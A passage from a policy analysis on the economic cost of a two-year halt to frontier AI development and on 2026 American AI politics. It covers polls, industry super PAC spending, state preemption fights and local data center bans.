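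Other news also pushed prices down that day. Oil was above $105 a barrel because of conflict in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year government bonds reached 5 percent, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88 percent. Some of the fall in the index would probably have happened without the essay.

Amodei had called for a slowdown, but nobody had imposed one. Luria said that the developers had not announced a moratorium on training, and he doubted that they were slowing down. If a halt would cut the index by 27.8 percent, investors would need to raise their estimate of its probability by only 1.7 percentage points to produce a fall of 0.48 percent. The small fall is therefore consistent with investors believing that a halt would be very costly but was still unlikely, and it doesn't show that a halt would cost little.

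### Less investment without a recession

EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) summarizes the forecasting firm's November analyses of what would happen if AI investment fell for any reason. Shearing, chief economist at Capital Economics, estimated that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth. His colleague Stephen Brown expected no recession as long as demand for AI services held up.

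A two-year halt would probably do less damage to the American economy than the dot-com crash did. Data centers take years to build, so developers would finish many of them even if they planned no more. Technology companies have hired few people during the AI boom. Foreign suppliers would also absorb much of the loss, because American factories make less of the equipment than they did in the 1990s.

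A halt would be harsher than the pullback Brown considered. A government order could remove the reason to finish a data center designed for training. Brown listed restrictions on data centers as a separate risk, and he also warned that falling share prices could reduce consumer spending. Aberdeen Investments, an asset manager, expects that a bursting AI bubble would cause a recession similar to the one in 2001.

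Real household wealth rose 5 percent in 2025. Chinn calculates that if it stayed flat for a year instead, consumption would grow by about one percentage point less and GDP by about two thirds of a point less. American households own roughly $190 trillion, so a $20 trillion loss would be about twice as large as that 5 percent gain. Doubling his result suggests that such a loss might reduce GDP growth by about 1.3 points.

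Adding the 0.3 points from lower investment brings the total to 1.6 points. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 percent would then grow by only 0.4 percent, and a small additional shock, such as a bank failure, would be enough to cause a recession. This estimate may be too high, because foreigners own some of the shares and prices partly recover within a year in the investor's model.

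Part of the loss might happen even without a halt. Capital Economics forecasts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, the year the investor's halt begins.

### How much safety a halt would have to buy

At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If a halt cost $20 trillion, the break-even reduction in the chance of everyone's death would be

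$20 trillion / $3,400 trillion = 0.0059

or about 0.6 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, the halt would have to remove about a seventeenth of it. At a risk of 1 percent, it would have to remove more than half.

But lost share value is a poor measure of how much worse off people are. A share is a claim on future profits, and profits can fall because somebody else gains. If a halt stops a company from replacing its clerks with AI, shareholders lose profits while the clerks keep their wages. Fear also lowers share prices without destroying any factories or skills. Between 2000 and 2002 the S&P 500 lost about half its value, yet the American economy produced about 1 percent more in 2001 than in 2000.

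Share prices can also understate the loss from a halt, because they don't include what customers would have gained beyond what they paid. A patient might pay $1,000 for a drug that adds ten healthy years to her life, but only the drug company's profit would affect its share price.

Lost output is a better starting point, though it also leaves out most of that patient's gain. The next table uses a GDP of $32 trillion and ignores discounting. Its last two rows use Wachter and Wachter's estimates of what AI could add to GDP and assume that a two-year halt delays the whole gain by two years.

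| What counts as the cost | Amount | Break-even fall in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share value lost at once | $20 trillion | 0.59 points |
| Share value still missing after a year | $12.7 trillion | 0.37 points |
| GDP 0.3% lower for two years | $0.19 trillion | 0.006 points |
| GDP 1.6% lower for two years | $1.0 trillion | 0.03 points |
| GDP 5% lower for two years | $3.2 trillion | 0.09 points |
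| A 5.4% gain arrives two years late | $3.5 trillion | 0.10 points |
| A 26% gain arrives two years late | $16.6 trillion | 0.49 points |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. For example, share prices fall partly because investors expect the lost output in the last two rows.

Even a severe recession would be a fairly small cost beside a 10 percent risk of extinction. If GDP were 5 percent lower for two years, the halt would break even by removing less than one hundredth of that risk. The delay to AI's benefits could matter much more, particularly if AI is as powerful as its developers expect. In the investor's model, where slower progress continues long after the halt, the lost AI revenue has a present value of $112 trillion. If all of that counted as a cost, the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 3.3 percentage points to break even. But revenue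 exaggerates the loss because it includes money that companies would have spent on chips, power and staff.

A halt could also do more harm by delaying medicine than by damaging markets. As with pacing, a two-year delay to treatments that would have prevented half of all deaths would be justified only if the risk fell by 0.8 points, which is more than any row in the table requires. People who expect such treatments soon therefore have a better argument against a halt than Sacks's, unless narrow medical AI could provide the treatments anyway.

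All these figures refer to the reduction in risk that lasts after development resumes. The investor doubts that two years is enough to solve the alignment problem, so even a reduction of 0.03 points might be too much to expect.

### Who would lose, and what could soften the shock

Workers at frontier developers, chipmakers and data center construction sites would lose jobs first. Bove reports that most of the jobs created by the AI boom are in construction. The American Edge Project, a technology industry advocacy group, expects the planned American data centers to create 4.7 million temporary jobs and almost 700,000 permanent ones. The group has a reason to choose generous numbers, but the ratio suggests that most of the jobs lost in a halt would have been temporary anyway, though an electrician could still lose several years of expected work.

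Taiwan and South Korea could suffer more than the United States, since they make much of the equipment and have smaller economies to absorb the loss. Lenders are also at risk. In November 2026, Apollo and Goldman Sachs arranged about $44 billion of notes to buy AI chips for SpaceX, with leases due to start in 2027. If a halt made the chips less valuable, whoever had to cover unpaid leases would lose money. Worried lenders might then stop financing companies outside AI.

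Some people would gain from a halt. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) argues that the AI boom takes construction workers and equipment away from other businesses. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling for decades. Mortgage rates had risen by more than a percentage point in a year, and home building had shrunk in six of the previous seven quarters. Baker isn't sure that AI caused the rise in interest rates. If it did, a halt could make homes cheaper to finance, and some of the workers who now build data centers could build houses.

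That shift would take time. To ease it, governments could let companies finish data centers and use them to run existing models, as the draft treaty would. They could also phase in the limits over a year or two so workers and suppliers could adjust. But a long warning would encourage developers to train as many powerful models as possible before the deadline, so the limits on the largest training runs would have to start immediately.

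The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to support spending. Rates were well above zero in late 2026, so it had more room to cut than in the 2020 pandemic, though high oil prices might make it hesitate. Bank regulators could reduce the danger in advance by limiting how much banks lend against AI chips. This would also help if the boom ended without a halt.

Governments should also say early what rules will apply when development resumes. In the investor's model, those rules affect share prices more than the length of the halt does. A promise to return to full speed on a fixed date would reassure markets most, but it would defeat the purpose of the halt if researchers still didn't know how to make the next models safe. Published safety conditions would leave investors with more uncertainty than a fixed date, but less than if they had to guess what a future regulator would demand.

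## Voters, industry money and American AI politics in 2026

In 2026 polls, most Americans said AI was developing too fast, but Congress passed no law to slow it down. Voters in dozens of towns did block or restrict AI data centers that year. Who would pay for each measure, and how soon, helps explain both results.

### What the polls measure

From September 24 to 28, the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent thought too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) chose "too quickly". The margin of error is 2.9 points. The interviews took place within three weeks of Amodei's call for a slowdown, so news coverage of his essay may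 have raised the "too quickly" figures somewhat.

The poll also asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Most people also rated economic growth highly, while about half did so for innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so their answers don't show which goal they would give up for another.

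A few polls have asked about trade-offs. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while only 9 percent preferred speed. Some of the 80 percent may not be accepting a sacrifice, because people who already think AI is moving too fast won't regard slower progress as one.

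Support for a policy can fall quickly when pollsters mention its cost. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll on climate change, 57 percent of Americans supported adding $1 a month to their electricity bills to fight it, while 68 percent opposed adding $10. Support for AI safety would probably fall in a similar way if pollsters attached a monthly cost to it.

People also dislike losing a service they already use. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that American users of generative AI would want an average of $98 to give it up for a month. A halt that leaves existing chatbots running should therefore meet much less resistance than one that withdraws them.

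The effect of naming a rival country in a poll question depends on the wording. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution. But the institute described caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people worried about China could choose it too. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. To test his argument fairly, pollsters would need to ask whether the United States should slow down even if China didn't.

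### How much AI matters to voters

In an NBC News exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). That figure probably exaggerates AI's importance, because a voter can have several major factors. The question also combined AI with data centers, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction would have given the same answer.

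AI was rarely the main issue on the campaign trail, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists voters' other urgent concerns, including grocery and gas prices, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration officers. Politicians who expect most people to vote on prices have little reason to risk a recession for AI safety, even if those voters would also like AI to slow down.

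Neither party had won voters' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. A party could still gain from the issue, but its leaders could not assume that voters would believe them.

### Why prevention wins few votes

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a rule costs five AI developers $10 billion each and lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, the rule is worth $1,000 to each American, or $330 billion in total. That is more than six times its cost, but each developer stands to lose $10 billion and can hire lobbyists to oppose the rule. A citizen who spends a week campaigning for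 it hardly changes its chances of passing, and if it passes, it protects people whether or not they campaigned.

Voters also seldom notice a disaster that didn't happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, examined how votes for the president's party across American counties changed with federal spending on disaster relief and preparation in the elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparation.

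Some relief reaches families as cash, so this may partly reflect families rewarding the party for the money rather than ignoring the value of prevention. Either way, a president gained more votes by paying for repairs than by preventing the damage.

Prevention sometimes makes a politician or an official popular. Americans honored Frances Kelsey for blocking thalidomide because they could see what it had done in other countries. An AI disaster limited to one country or industry might likewise make prevention popular elsewhere, and would probably do more for safety laws than any poll. But a government that prevents human extinction would have no such example to show voters.

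Timing makes this worse. If a two-year halt began in January 2027, share prices would fall at once, and construction workers could lose their jobs well before the presidential election in November 2028, while the danger it reduced might have been several years away. *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014), by Healy and Gabriel Lenz, found that American voters judge presidents mainly by the economy in the election year, although they say they want to judge the whole term. A president who imposed a halt would therefore prefer to do it early in the term and ease the limits before the next election, even if the safety research was unfinished.

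These obstacles are much smaller for disclosure laws, which cost developers little and don't threaten anyone's job. The measures most likely to pass are therefore those that change the least. Stronger measures are still possible, though. In 2026, for instance, some of the industry's own money went toward supporting regulation.

### What industry money bought in the midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

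The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, favors stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

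The table shows some of the main contests, with figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
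| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, and the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |
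| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

The New York primary was by far the most expensive of these contests. Leading the Future wanted to defeat Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner, Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. The money may have had more effect on legislators elsewhere, who learned that writing an AI safety law could bring $8 million in spending against them.

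After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Backing safe candidates earns goodwill from people who will soon be in Congress and makes a committee look more powerful than it is. A committee that backs 60 certain winners and 8 candidates who all lose close races can still advertise an 88 percent success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic in the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

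Public First overstated the November results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so many of the Republicans in the table would probably have lost even if no AI money had been spent, and one of them had Public First's support. White's headline figure of $250 million also combines AI money with a larger amount from crypto companies, including $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

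Still, the results give politicians less reason to fear the industry. Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025 and finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future's biggest general election spending was in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews won after attacking her opponent as "Data Center Darline".

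### The fight over state laws

Preemption would help developers most if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them. The table lists the main attempts since 2025.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | A provision in the federal budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | A provision in the annual defense bill | Congress left it out |
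| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws | In force, but had not settled the question in court |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a national standard | Not law |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Contested, and not a statute |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties | Not law, and one of its authors wants major changes |

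Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called the defense bill the White House's second major defeat in Congress that year. A coalition of technology companies had lobbied for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump then issued an executive order, which also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

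Federal pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law that mainly requires giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

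Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't easily follow dozens of different rules. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposes preemption, counted around 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. A large state can also end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislature, since a developer will rarely build a separate model for California.

The industry's estimate of the savings is much less convincing. According to S&P Global (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association calculated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion, or $60 billion a year, through cheaper purchases and higher tax revenue. Federal taxes amount to about 17 percent of GDP, so if all the savings came from taxes, state rules would have to be costing the economy about $350 billion a year. The frontier safety laws cost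 developers only millions, so they can't account for much of that.

Opponents reply that Congress would remove protections it has not replaced. The Progressive Caucus mentions facial recognition errors, deepfakes and chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Few of these concerns involve catastrophic risk, but they help explain the 99 to 1 vote. Parents' groups and state officials who have never thought about losing control of AI still have a reason to defend states' right to regulate it.

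The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the White House framework, which would also shield developers from lawsuits (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). An early draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that the plan did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

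A federal law's effect on safety depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules. With a ceiling, states can't require more than Congress does. If the federal rule required only a published safety plan, Illinois could no longer require its yearly audit. With a floor, Illinois could keep the audit, and the federal minimum would apply in states that have no law. On November 19, Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, called for a floor.

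A floor is better for catastrophic risk because it raises the weakest rules without weakening the strongest. But it would leave companies with much of the patchwork they complain about. Courts would also have to decide which rules are "more protective", which is difficult when one law requires stricter audits and the other requires faster incident reports.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. He wants a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that replaces state laws, while many Democrats want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Unless one side gives way, state laws will probably remain the main American rules for frontier developers.

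### Why data center bans win

On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In Pataskala, Ohio, more than 70 percent supported adding a ban on large data centers to the city's charter, so the council can't approve one without asking voters again. The campaign group Conserve Ohio supported such amendments in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed them.

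Residents of Piqua, another Ohio city, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned $1 billion data center, which could use up to 1.4 gigawatts of power. Stanciuc reports that the only measure decided in developers' favor was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Opponents of data centers often chose where to hold these votes, so 40 out of 41 is a poor guide to national opinion. But in the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their own community.

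Voters were mainly worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Some also resented the tax breaks for data centers, which may cost Texas $3.3 billion. This reverses the usual politics of prevention, because the residents have the most to lose and can organize at a town meeting, while the people who would benefit from the computing power live all over the world. Residents can also see the site and know at once whether they have won.

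This opposition has reached state governments. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on data center construction. In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott told regulators in September to stop issuing data center permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November election, according to Smith, a far stronger reaction than to Amodei's essay. Some of the fall may have reflected other things investors expected from a Democratic Congress.

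### What a construction ban does for safety

Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. If the country's computing power would otherwise double every year, and bans in those states cancelled 45 percent of each year's growth, doubling would take about 19 months instead of 12. A seven-month delay could be valuable if safety researchers used it well.

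The real delay would probably be much shorter. Training runs don't need to be near customers, so developers can move them to another state or country. Many sites are already under construction, and better training methods would keep making existing chips more productive. Developers short of computing power might also raise prices for customers before cutting their own research. In that case, hospitals and small businesses would lose more than the frontier projects that safety advocates worry about.

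The local bans also contain no safety conditions, such as requirements to test models, protect their weights or let inspectors see what the chips are doing. Under Hinojosa's proposal, a developer that solved its water and power problems could build again, even if its next model were dangerous. As protection against catastrophic risk, the bans are a crude form of pacing that could end as soon as electricity became cheaper.

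Its main value for safety may be political. Governors have now won elections while promising to obstruct a large, growing industry. Before 2026, a politician could reasonably think voters would punish that. These wins make stronger limits on AI easier to imagine, though people's votes to protect their water supply don't show that they support a treaty on superintelligence.

### Would job losses make slowing popular?

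Job losses could create a larger and more lasting movement. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night. A worker whose job is at risk doesn't need to believe AI could cause human extinction to want it to slow down. Layoffs are also easy to see, and the people affected may already have a union to organize them.

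But many measures that protect jobs would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. In 2023 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a human safety driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Such a law would help Theusch, but it wouldn't restrict which models frontier developers could train. It could even shift investment from self-driving trucks to software that needs no permission to operate.

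Protecting workers and reducing catastrophic risk overlap more when the worry is about future models. If office workers expect the next generation of AI to replace them, a limit on training would protect their jobs and give safety researchers more time. The tax on AI chips that Jones suggests could do some of both, particularly if part of the money helped people who lose their jobs.

The alliance would be fragile, because its members want different things. A government could satisfy many workers with generous unemployment pay or a share of AI profits, and their support for a slowdown might then disappear even though the risk had not changed. A halt would also put electricians and builders at data center sites out of work, so their unions might side with the AI companies.
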